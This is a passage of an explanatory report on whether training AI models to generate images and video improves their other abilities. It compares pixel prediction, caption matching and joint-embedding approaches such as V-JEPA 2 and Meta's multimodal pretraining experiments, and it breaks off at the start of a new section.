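# Image and video generation: whether it matters for general AI, and why AI labs invest in it

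## What generation and understanding mean, and how one could help the other

Image and video generation uses machine-learning models to produce new pictures or footage, usually from a written description. Some companies build these generators alongside the large language models that power chatbots and coding assistants. Others build language models that accept pictures as input but don't produce them. Researchers disagree about how much a company loses scientifically by not working on generation.

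Visual understanding means taking in images or video and answering questions about them, describing them or acting on them. A model that looks at a chart of monthly sales and reports a fall in March is doing this. Visual generation means producing new images or video, such as drawing that chart. General capability is skill across many kinds of cognitive task, such as reasoning, coding, science and computer use. For the sales chart, it includes choosing the right figures, allowing for the season and working out why sales fell in March. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. An image generator can draw an attractive chart whose bars don't correspond to any data, and a language model that has never generated an image can write a ten-line program that plots the chart correctly.

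*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score general capability. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory and on-the-spot reasoning, and each counts for 10 percent of the total. One of the ten is visual processing, in which perception counts for 4 points, generation for 3, visual reasoning for 2 and the speed of scanning a scene for 1. An AI that could do everything except make images and video would therefore score 97 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. More importantly, the weights don't measure how much perception or generation contributes to the other nine abilities,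 which is what the dispute is about. Hendrycks and colleagues do note one such contribution from visual understanding, since weak visual reasoning limits what AI agents can do in complex digital environments.

### How models learn to generate

Language models learn by next-token prediction. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, give the standard formula:

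$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to give real text a higher probability. The penalty at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent and 4.6 for a probability of 1 percent. To generate text, the model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. A model that produces its output piece by piece in this way is called autoregressive.

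The same method can produce pictures if each picture is represented as a sequence. Early systems predicted one pixel at a time, which took a lot of computation. Later systems use a visual tokenizer, a separate network that has learned a fixed set of codes for small visual patterns, to turn a picture into a much shorter sequence of those codes. The model then predicts the next code as it would predict the next word.

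Diffusion works differently, and Zhao and colleagues still rated it ahead of autoregressive methods for image quality in 2025. The training procedure that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out is short. Take a picture from the training data. Choose a noise level at random from 1,000 steps, mix in that much random noise, and ask the network what noise went in. Then correct the network according to its error, and repeat with another picture. The quantity that training makes as small as possible is

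$$L=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\,\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t\right)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $t$ is the step and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The expression inside the inner brackets is the noisy picture. As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. With the settings of Ho and colleagues, the clean picture has a weight of only about 0.6 percent at the last step, which is too little to see. A network that can identify the noise can also recover the clean picture by subtracting the noise from the noisy picture.

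To generate a picture, the system reverses the procedure. It starts from pure noise, and at each step it removes a little of the noise the network predicts and adds some fresh randomness, until a new picture remains. Text-to-image systems also give the network an encoding of the user's description, so that each prediction depends on the text. Video models do the same with many frames together.

A network can guess well at what lies under heavy noise only if it has learned regularities of the visible world, for instance that a cup has one handle and that shadows fall away from the lamp. It has to learn these even though neither method explicitly teaches it what objects are. This is much of the reason people hope that generation can help with understanding.

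### Vision-language models, unified models and world models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text but produces only text, so it can read a sales chart but can't generate an image of one. An encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model generates text from them.

A unified multimodal model learns both to understand and to generate images. Developers can train one by turning images into tokens and having the model predict text and image tokens autoregressively, or by corrupting both kinds of token and having the model restore them. They can also combine next-token prediction for text with diffusion, or the closely related flow matching, for images. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes this last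 combination as widely used and strong in practice.

The word "unified" can mislead, though, because the two skills may share little within the model. *What Generation Knows* (2026) explains that understanding relies on high-level meaning and generation on fine visual detail. For example, a model can recognise a dog after discarding almost everything about its fur, but it needs that detail to draw the dog. Many unified models therefore contain one image encoder for understanding and another for generation. The existence of such a model is not evidence that either skill improved the other.

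"World model" is the loosest of these terms. In the usual robotics sense, a world model predicts how an environment will change, given its current state and an action. The state can be a video frame, a compact list of numbers or a set of symbols, so a world model need not produce images or video. Other writers apply the term to any generator of realistic video. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found no accepted definition and recommended separating predictive world models, which forecast the results of actions to support decisions, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic sights and sounds but may not allow control. Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher whose start-up World Labs works in this area, sorts world models by output: renderers produce pixels, simulators predict changes of state and planners propose actions.

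Researchers disagree about how useful it is for a model to predict pixels. Yann LeCun, a leading critic of pixel prediction, argues that a model that must reproduce every pixel wastes capacity on unimportant visual detail, such as the exact pattern of leaves on a moving tree. He favours joint-embedding prediction, which trains a model to predict an abstract summary of the missing part of an image or video instead of its pixels. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory replies, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), that reconstructing pixels is a good way to find out what a compressed summary has lost, though perfect pixels should not be the final goal. The team adds that only testing can settle how much reconstruction matters, which seems right.

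### Four routes from generation to general AI

Visual generation could matter for general AI in four quite different ways, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The most direct form of help is transfer, an improvement in one skill caused by training on another. The argument for it is that captions leave out a lot of detail. The caption "A bicycle against a wall" doesn't describe how the chain meets the wheels. A model can match pictures with captions without learning this, but it has to learn something about chains to draw the bicycle, and that might later help it answer a question about a repair. The argument against transfer is the conflict between meaning and detail described above. Wu, Diao and colleagues note that the two training objectives may reinforce each other, compete for the model's capacity, or merely coexist.

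The right test compares two models of the same size and computing budget, only one of which spends part of its training on generation. If that model does better at tasks that don't involve making pictures, transfer has occurred. Equal or lower scores are evidence against transfer. Which tasks improve matters at least as much as the size of the gain, because better judgement of distances in photographs doesn't imply better coding or scientific reasoning. The model that learns to generate has often trained on more pictures, which alone might explain the gain, so the other model should train on the same pictures without learning to produce them.

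A model might also draw in order to reason. In this approach, usually called generate-then-answer, the model draws an intermediate image and looks at it before replying. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) distinguishes this from transfer because the help comes while the model is answering rather than from its training. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a geometry problem in which one extra line makes a right angle visible, so that looking at the diagram replaces a long algebraic argument.

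*Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how generation could help understanding. When a glass of water tips over, people picture the water spreading and reach for a towel before they put anything into words. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that descriptions of such scenes are ambiguous and lose detail, and that much physical knowledge is easier to show than to state. For example, a person can sketch the arc of a thrown ball without calculating it. The paper limits this claim to certain tasks, mainly physical and spatial ones. A picture of a chessboard adds nothing, for instance, because the position fits into a line of text.

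Even where pictures help, a model need not generate them, and those it generates may be wrong. Su and colleagues give the example of fitting a new sofa into a crowded room. A model could call a measuring tool, write code that draws a floor plan, or generate an image of the rearranged room. To find out whether the sofa fits through the door, they recommend the measuring tool, because a full visual simulation would take a lot of computation and might be wrong. They also suggest that a model can check a robot's plan by generating the next frame and rejecting the plan if the gripper hits a glass. This check works only if the generator gets the physics right. A generator with poor physics may draw a clean grasp for a plan that would break the glass, which would make the model more confident in a bad plan.

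A model would support this route if it answered more accurately with its own drawings than with written reasoning that used similar compute, and if its accuracy dropped when someone swapped the drawing for an irrelevant one. Finding no gain in accuracy would count against this route, and so would a gain that a simple tool or a few lines of code could match with less compute.

Generated worlds could be used to train and test agents (AI systems that take actions, including robots) and to plan their actions. This would help because real robots are slow and break things. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, list the uses: learning behaviour, planning, simulation, evaluation and producing extra training data. These uses depend on predicting the effects of actions correctly, however good the video looks. If a robot pushes a cup to the left and the video shows it sliding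 to the right, the clip may look natural, but a robot that learned from it would learn the wrong thing. Hou and colleagues therefore don't count a model as a world model merely because it generates plausible video; its predictions must also change correctly with the action. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) makes the related point that an internal state built mainly for producing images can yield good footage and still fail as a basis for planning.

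This route would gain support if agents that practised in the generated world did better in the real environment than agents that did not, or if the ranking of several robot controllers in the generated world matched their ranking in the laboratory. It fails if agents learn to exploit the generator's mistakes, or if small errors accumulate until a long simulation is useless. A world model that predicts abstract states would make generating pictures unnecessary here if it supported equally good planning with less computation.

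An image generator may attract users and revenue that help a company fund other research, whatever the model itself learns. It may also bring in data about what people want, or draw staff who would not otherwise have joined. The evidence for whether generation helps in these ways is commercial. Income above the cost of running the generator would count in favour, as would users who come for pictures and stay for other things, or engineers who move from video to work on agents. A product that loses money and users would count against, as would one whose customers would have subscribed anyway. Even complete success would not make generation special, since any profitable product could pay for research in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly exclude economic value from their definition of AGI because the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent.

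### Necessary, useful, or the best use of the next unit of compute

Chips and researchers that a company assigns to generation are not available for reasoning models. The value of that forgone alternative is the opportunity cost of generation, and it is the main consideration against all four routes. It also makes it necessary to distinguish three claims that people often treat as one.

The strongest claim is that generation is necessary for a system to become generally capable. One generally capable system that cannot make pictures would refute this. No such system can exist under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because 3 of its 100 points are for generation. But this makes generation necessary only by definition. It gives a company no reason to expect an image generator to improve a system's mathematics, and the company could leave those 3 points until last.

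People also often conclude too much from arguments about data. The Shanghai team holds that internet images, video and text are the only source of physical experience that currently scales to the diversity a world model needs. If so, a model that acts in the physical world may well have to learn from video, but that doesn't mean it has to generate video, since joint-embedding prediction learns from the same footage.

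Saying that generation is useful is a much weaker claim. It is true if generation improves any skill, by any amount, through even one route. A controlled experiment can establish this, and a single success in spatial reasoning would be enough.

Whether generation is the best use of additional compute depends on the alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one more unit of compute raises a model's reasoning score by 0.1 points if used for generation and by 0.5 points if used for reasoning itself. Generation then helps, but less than using the same compute for reasoning. Returns usually diminish, however, so a company that has already put most of its budget into reasoning may gain more from its first unit on generation than from another unit on reasoning. A generator that earns more than it costs also enlarges the budget for everything else, although the company may still be short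 of chips or researchers in the meantime. A company may therefore leave generation out even if it accepts that generation teaches a model something, or build a generator for the income even if it doubts this.

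## Learning to see: Image GPT, CLIP and V-JEPA 2

Researchers tested the transfer argument on recognition, the ability to tell what a picture shows, well before today's image generators existed. *Image GPT*, OpenAI's account of a 2020 project, argues for generation using "analysis by synthesis", the idea that a model that can produce varied pictures of recognisable objects has probably learned what kinds of object there are. For example, a model has to recognise a dog from the top half of a photograph, and know that dogs have legs, to fill in the bottom half convincingly. Nobody has to label the photograph, so a model could learn this way from almost any picture on the internet.

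LeCun objects that predicting pixels wastes capacity on detail that has little to do with what the picture shows. Even a 128-by-128 picture has 16,384 pixels, and a model that predicts pixels is penalized for every wrong guess, whether the pixel belongs to a dog's face or to the gravel behind it. A small model might reduce its total penalty more by learning about gravel than by learning about dogs.

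Both arguments could be right, so the cost of each method matters as much as its accuracy.

### Image GPT: predicting pixels in order

For Image GPT, OpenAI took the architecture of its language model GPT-2 and trained it on pictures instead of text. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues describe how they shrank each picture to between 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels, reduced its colours to a palette of 512 and laid its rows end to end, which gave a sequence of 1,024 to 4,096 colours. The model then predicted each pixel from all the earlier ones and was penalised, as language models are, for giving the correct answer a low probability.

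The four versions had between 76 million and 6.8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. All four trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, without the category labels. The largest also trained on 100 million pictures from the web.

Chen and colleagues used a linear probe to find out what the models had learned about objects. They froze each model, recorded its internal activations (its "features") for each photograph, and trained a very simple classifier to name the photograph's category from those features. Such a classifier can succeed only if the features already separate categories, such as dogs and cats, fairly cleanly.

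Learning to predict pixels taught the models to recognize what was in pictures. On 32-by-32 pictures, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 41.9 percent for the smallest model to 60.3 percent for one with 1.4 billion parameters. Accuracy also rose during training as each model got better at predicting pixels, as one would expect from analysis by synthesis. When Chen and colleagues then trained the whole 1.4-billion-parameter model to classify 48-by-48 pictures, it reached 72.6 percent, compared with 53.2 percent for the same network without the earlier pixel training.

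The best features were in the middle of the network. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers build an overall description of the picture and the later ones turn it into a guess about the next pixel. If so, a good part of the network does work that isn't needed for recognition.

Image GPT needed far more parameters and computing than contrastive methods to get similar results. Contrastive methods train a network to give similar summaries to two altered copies of the same photograph and different summaries to different photographs, so the network never has to reproduce pixels. The 6.8-billion-parameter Image GPT scored 68.7 percent with features from one layer and 72.0 percent with features from five. SimCLR, a contrastive method, scored 76.5 percent with 375 million parameters and 69.3 percent with only 24 million. OpenAI estimated that the 1.4-billion-parameter Image GPT needed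 about 2,500 days of computing on a single V100 chip, about 36 times the roughly 70 days that MoCo, another contrastive method, needed for a similar result.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because SimCLR and MoCo used higher-resolution images. But Image GPT used low-resolution images because predicting the pixels of larger ones would have taken too much compute. OpenAI concluded that the compute required and the lower accuracy made Image GPT impractical to use.

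Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind returned to Image GPT's method, next-pixel prediction, in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*. They trained a range of models on 32-by-32 pictures and measured how accuracy grew with compute. They estimate that the method would reach 80 percent accuracy on ImageNet with about $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, and that DINO, which compares altered copies of a picture, gets comparable results with $2.1\times10^{20}$. Next-pixel prediction would therefore need nearly 5,000 times as much compute.

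That estimate is a long extrapolation. Yan and colleagues checked their trend with a run of $3.5\times10^{20}$ operations, which scored 46.41 percent against a prediction of 46.39, but reaching 80 percent would take almost 3,000 times as much compute. They expect next-pixel prediction to become feasible within five years as training compute grows. That may be right, though methods that need less compute would benefit from the same growth. They also found that as compute grows, the ideal amount of training data grows three to five times faster for generation than for classification. A company that uses its compute to train the best possible generator therefore won't get the best possible recogniser from the same run.

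### CLIP: matching pictures with captions

In 2021 OpenAI published a method for training a model to learn about images from their captions instead of by predicting pixels. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the internet. They first trained a model to predict each caption word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words a caption contained, regardless of order.

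Radford and colleagues then trained the model to match whole captions with pictures instead of predicting words. This made learning another four times more efficient, or about 12 times as efficient as the original approach. They called the system CLIP.

CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text, and each produces a list of numbers. For a batch of $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions, training makes the lists for the true pairs more similar and those for the other $N^2-N$ combinations less similar. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of picture $i$ and caption $j$, multiplied by a scale that the model learns, the loss is

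$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for a picture, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right picture for a caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. To match a photograph of a dog to its caption among that many, a model has to identify the dog, and perhaps what sort of dog it is and where it is. It doesn't have to predict whether the caption says "my dog" or "our puppy".

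CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible categories and picking the closest. It matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older recognition network, on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

This is only indirect evidence about image generation, since the slow model in the comparison produced text. It does show that predicting an exact output can be wasteful when many outputs would do equally well, which applies to the pixels of fur and gravel at least as much as to the words of a caption. Unlike Image GPT, CLIP also had the help of descriptions that people had already written for its pictures.

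The original CLIP is also dated, but its method is still in use. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) lists CLIP, SigLIP and Perception Encoder as popular encoders for vision-language models that answer questions about video. All three learn from pictures paired with captions, and developers choose them mainly because their features already correspond well to language. The companies behind the largest commercial models say little about their encoders, so this describes mainly the models whose designs are public. Those models can recognise objects and answer questions with encoders that never learned to generate images, so generation isn't necessary for recognition. Meta has separately tested whether adding image generation to a language model's training improves the model further.

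### V-JEPA 2: predicting a summary

Captions rarely include details such as how a hand tilts a cup or which way a drawer slides, so a model that learns from captions may not learn them. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learns from video without using captions or reconstructing pixels. It follows an approach LeCun (2022) proposed in a position paper on how machines might learn to predict and plan.

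LeCun's argument starts from a difference between text and video. A language model can assign probabilities to several possible next words, but no model can list every possible next frame of a video. Suppose a ball hits a post and could bounce left or right. If a model must predict a single frame and is scored on the squared error of each pixel, its best prediction is the average, a faint ball on both sides. A diffusion model avoids this by generating one sharp possibility, but it still has to fill in the grass and the crowd. AMI Labs, the company LeCun now leads, says on its website that much real-world sensor data is unpredictable and that generative approaches don't work well on it.

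Joint-embedding prediction changes what the model has to predict. V-JEPA 2 cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels across, and removes some of them. An encoder turns the remaining blocks into lists of numbers, or embeddings, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the embeddings of the missing blocks. Another copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the correct answers. Assran and colleagues write the training objective as

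$$\min_{\theta,\phi,\Delta_y}\;\left\|P_\phi\big(\Delta_y,E_\theta(x)\big)-\mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big)\right\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the clip with blocks missing, $y$ is the complete clip, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\Delta_y$ marks the positions of the missing blocks. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, taken over the missing blocks only.

If the encoder gave every clip the same embedding, the predictor would always be right and the model would have learned nothing. Two precautions guard against this collapse. The weights of the second encoder, $\bar\theta$, are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights, and the stop-gradient operation, sg, keeps training from adjusting the target embeddings to make them easier to predict.

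The model can therefore ignore whatever it can't predict, such as smoke or glints on metal in the surgical video studied in *OmniRAS* (2026). But *OmniRAS* also warns that a falling loss doesn't show that the features are improving, because the targets the model is trained to predict change as the encoder changes. Developers of a joint-embedding model therefore need separate tests to find out whether training is working. Image GPT was trained to predict pixels, which don't change during training, and a lower loss went with better recognition.

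Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, with encoders of up to one billion parameters. They then froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on its features, much as Chen and colleagues had done, though with a more powerful classifier. These are the accuracies they report for encoders of roughly one to two billion parameters:

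| Encoder | What it learns from | Motion (Something-Something v2) | Human actions (Kinetics-400) | Objects (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Predicting embeddings of video | 75.3% | 86.6% | 84.6% |
| SigLIP2 | Matching captions | 49.9% | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder | Matching captions | 55.4% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 50.7% | 83.6% | 86.1% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Reconstructing pixels of video | 56.1% | 82.8% | 71.4% |

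V-JEPA 2 is far ahead on motion and somewhat behind the caption-trained encoders on the other two tests, which a model can mostly solve from a single frame. The results don't show that joint-embedding prediction accounts for the whole lead on motion. SigLIP2, Perception Encoder and DINOv2 are image encoders that process video one frame at a time. V-JEPA 2 also trained on unlabelled clips from Something-Something v2, though not the test clips. VideoMAEv2 is the closest comparison, since it learns from video by reconstructing pixels, but its scores come from an earlier paper that may have used a different classifier. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training data prevent a direct comparison of methods.

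The V-JEPA 2 team's test with a language model controls for more variables. They connected different frozen encoders to the same seven-billion-parameter language model, trained each combination on the same 18 million examples, and asked questions about videos. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3 percent across seven benchmarks, against 49.1 for Perception Encoder and 48.1 for SigLIP2. An encoder trained without captions can evidently work well with a language model, although this test also compares a video encoder with image encoders.

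A later version, V-JEPA 2.1, adds a training loss for the visible blocks. *Human-JEPA* (2026), which adapts V-JEPA 2.1 to footage of people, credits this loss with the model's more detailed features for each part of a picture.

### Planning for a robot without drawing the future

Assran and colleagues also used V-JEPA 2 to control a robot arm. They froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video and records of the arm's movements. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the embedding of the next frame after a given arm movement.

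To plan, the system receives a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in its new place, and encodes it. It samples 800 possible movements, predicts the embedding each would lead to without generating an image, and measures how far each prediction is from the goal. It then samples again near the best candidates. After ten rounds, the arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

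The team tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It picked up a cup and moved it to the right place in 80 percent of trials, and a box in 65 percent. Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating recorded movements, succeeded in 15 percent of trials with the cup and 10 percent with the box. V-JEPA 2-AC did worse when the task was only to grasp the box, succeeding in 25 percent of trials.

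The comparison most directly relevant to generation is with Cosmos, a seven-billion-parameter video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. Assran and colleagues trained it further on the same robot recordings and used it to plan in one of the laboratories. Cosmos and V-JEPA 2-AC each grasped the box in 20 percent of trials there. V-JEPA 2-AC also grasped the cup in 60 percent of trials and completed the pick-and-place tasks in 80 percent with the cup and 50 percent with the box, while Cosmos never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task.

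On the same chip, Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement using 80 samples per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds using 800. That makes V-JEPA 2-AC about 150 times faster per sample.

The difference in speed is better established than the difference in success. Each success rate comes from only ten trials, and Cosmos could evaluate only a tenth as many movements. The team that built V-JEPA 2-AC also adapted Cosmos for the comparison, and as far as they knew, nobody had tried it on this kind of task before. To get V-JEPA 2-AC working, the researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found a suitable one, and for pick-and-place tasks they supplied photographs of the intermediate steps. The experiment didn't cover other uses of generated worlds in robotics, such as training and testing.

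### LeCun's company

LeCun left Meta to develop this approach at AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs in Paris. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Investors clearly found the argument persuasive, but the company has little to sell so far. Co-founder Michael Rabbat confirmed that AMI was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or dates, according to *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz that relays a TechCrunch report.

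AMI's researchers released three related papers in one week of October 2026. *AMI + JEPA* (2026), a French Tech Journal newsletter that follows the company, describes H-JEPA, a system in which several joint-embedding models plan at different time scales and the higher levels set goals for the lower ones. Its developers claim that using three levels raised success in a simulated maze from 18 to 73 percent. A second project, RoboJEPA, scaled the predictor to eight billion parameters across several kinds of robot, and its developers claim that planning improves predictably with compute. Other groups have yet to replicate either result.

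One weakness of the method is that the model can discard details a robot needs. According to the newsletter, a third paper explains why simple next-step prediction of embeddings fails for robot control and proposes a remedy, inverse dynamics, which generally means working out which action led from one state to the next.

LeCun also makes a much broader claim, that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He said this at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). The evidence about pixels doesn't support this claim, because language models don't predict pixels. If anything, his criticism of pixel prediction is a reason for a company that builds language models to leave out image generation.

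### Reconstruction without the expense

Masked-image pretraining is the best evidence that predicting pixels isn't inherently wasteful. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides many patches of an image and learns to reconstruct their pixels from the rest. It predicts all the missing patches at once rather than pixel by pixel, and its encoder processes only the visible patches, which saves a lot of computation. Yan and colleagues put its training compute at $4.6\times10^{20}$ operations, about twice that of DINO and roughly 2,000 times less than their estimate for next-pixel prediction at comparable accuracy. Image GPT's approach therefore seems to need so much computation mainly because it predicts individual pixels in order, and much less because it uses pixels as the target.

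Joint-embedding prediction may still need less computation. *World Models* reports that it used substantially less than masked autoencoders on images. But tests on frozen features, such as those in the table above, may also make reconstruction look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Image GPT that filled in hidden pixels instead of predicting the next one. With the model frozen, its ImageNet accuracy was 6 points lower than the original's. After further training of the whole network on classification, it scored 66.5 percent, against 66.3 for the original. The network had learned something useful from reconstruction that a simple classifier on the frozen features couldn't extract. This matters in practice because developers of vision-language models can also train the encoder further together with the language model, which Assran and colleagues found gave better results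 than freezing it.

Diffusion models can help with recognition too. Researchers add a little noise to a photograph, feed it to a trained image generator and record the activations partway through the network. A small classifier can use these features to name objects, and other programs can use them to outline an object or to find the same part, such as a dog's ear, in two photographs. This supports analysis by synthesis, since the generator learned these features only to remove noise. It is weaker evidence for training a generator just to do recognition, because the features are a by-product of training it to make pictures, so they are attractive mainly to a company that already has a generator.

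Some designs combine the two kinds of prediction. PAN 2, a world model that Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, first predicts how an internal representation will change and then turns the prediction into video. WAM, the Emirati state news agency, reports in *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) that this makes it possible to check predictions against what actually happens. Joint-embedding models lack this check, and the Shanghai team quoted earlier wanted pixel reconstruction for much the same reason. The university has published PAN 2's weights and training code, so other researchers can test whether reconstruction makes the model's predictions more accurate or only easier to inspect.

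## Meta's pretraining experiments: does training on image generation improve other skills?

Image GPT and V-JEPA 2 learned from pictures or video alone, so their results can't show whether a language model gets better at anything else when it also learns to generate images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han, Tong and colleagues, August 2026), from Meta and the University of Oxford, tested this directly by training dozens of small models on different amounts of text, visual understanding and image generation. Training on text improved both visual skills, and training on visual understanding improved image generation, but training on image generation left language and visual understanding roughly unchanged.

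### The design

The standard model in these experiments has 2.3 billion parameters and uses 1.5 billion of them for any one token. It learns text by next-token prediction and images by flow matching, the relative of diffusion mentioned earlier. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, an earlier Meta study that used the same method, write the training objective in a form that, with the weights used here, becomes

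$$z_t=(1-t)\,\epsilon+t\,z_0,\qquad L=L_{\text{text}}+3\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|v_\theta(z_t,t)-(z_0-\epsilon)\right\|^2\right]$$

As in the diffusion formula, $\epsilon$ is the noise, but here $z_0$ is the clean picture and $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean picture). The network's estimate, $v_\theta$, should match $z_0-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the picture. Generation takes 25 small steps, each in the direction the network predicts.

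A frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, one of the caption-matching encoders described earlier, turns each picture into 256 tokens. The model uses these tokens for both understanding and generating pictures, and a separate decoder turns the tokens it generates into pixels. All the pictures come from a collection of about 350 million captioned Shutterstock images. The model is trained on understanding by predicting captions from pictures, and on generation by predicting pictures from captions.

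In each series of runs, Han and colleagues held one skill's data at 50 billion tokens and added between 0 and 200 billion tokens of another skill's data. They tested language skills with 11 tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge. To test visual understanding, they trained each model further on about seven million question-and-answer examples, then ran it on 16 benchmarks covering everyday photographs, scientific diagrams, charts and documents, and spatial judgement.

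This design favours generation, since the model with the most generation data trained on five times as many tokens in this stage as the model with none, and on more pictures. The absence of a gain is therefore stronger evidence that training on generation doesn't improve other skills.

### An uneven exchange

Adding text improved scores on all four groups of visual benchmarks and made generated pictures match their prompts better. It even helped the model generate pictures without a prompt, so better reading of prompts can't be the whole explanation. Adding understanding data also improved generation but slightly lowered language scores. Han and colleagues attribute this to the captions, which differ from ordinary web text. Tong and colleagues had similarly found that adding captioned pictures made a model worse at predicting text, while adding video without captions did not.

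Adding generation data changed language and visual understanding only slightly, and in no clear direction. The pattern was the same when the team replaced the SigLIP 2 tokens with raw pixels, separate encoders for visual understanding and generation, or image codes that the model predicted autoregressively. The raw-pixel test is particularly useful because the standard setup's frozen encoder can't improve, which might have hidden a benefit to the model's visual features.

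The team then fixed the total at one trillion tokens and varied each skill's share. In the results below, perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A value of 16 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. DPG-Bench scores how well pictures follow detailed prompts.

| Text / understanding / generation | Text perplexity (lower is better) | Language tests | Visual questions | DPG-Bench | Image loss (lower is better) |
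|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 45 / 45% | 19.27 | 41.89% | 32.7% | 0.326 | 0.298 |
| 50 / 5 / 45% | 16.05 | 45.26% | 35.0% | 0.358 | 0.279 |
| 50 / 25 / 25% | 15.98 | 46.59% | 37.0% | 0.385 | 0.280 |
| 50 / 45 / 5% | 16.03 | 46.14% | 37.8% | 0.392 | 0.293 |
| 70 / 25 / 5% | 15.68 | 46.86% | 38.5% | 0.450 | 0.287 |

With text held at 50 percent of the training mix, cutting image generation from 45 to 5 percent and giving the difference to image understanding raised the visual-question score by 2.8 points. Generated images also followed prompts better, even though the model trained less on generating them. Only the image loss, which measures how well the model predicts the images themselves, got worse.

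Small differences in these results mean little. The team used only one random seed, and scores on visual questions differ by more than a point between some neighbouring mixtures, without any pattern. For example, the scores were 36.1, 35.0 and 36.8 with text at 20, 30 and 40 percent.

The largest runs trained a model with 13.5 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. It was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small subnetworks, or experts, so only about 1.5 billion parameters were active at a time. Cutting image generation from 25 to 5 percent of the tokens and using those tokens for text instead raised the language score from 52.86 to 54.31 percent and the visual-question score from 41.42 to 43.08. Prompt following improved slightly, and a standard measure of image quality got slightly worse.

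These runs suggest that more text is a better use of training than more image generation. They don't retest whether generation itself helps or harms other skills, because every run included some generation and the extra text could account for the whole gain.

The large runs also tested when to introduce pictures. A model trained without pictures for the first 60 percent of training did worse than one trained with them from the start, even though both received the same number of image tokens. It scored 40.66 percent on visual questions, against 41.42, and about a point lower on language. In smaller models, Han and colleagues found that a longer text-only phase left the model paying less attention to the picture when it wrote a caption. These results favour introducing pictures early, but they aren't evidence that training on image generation helps, because both large models were trained to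 generate images.

### Removing a colour from one side of training

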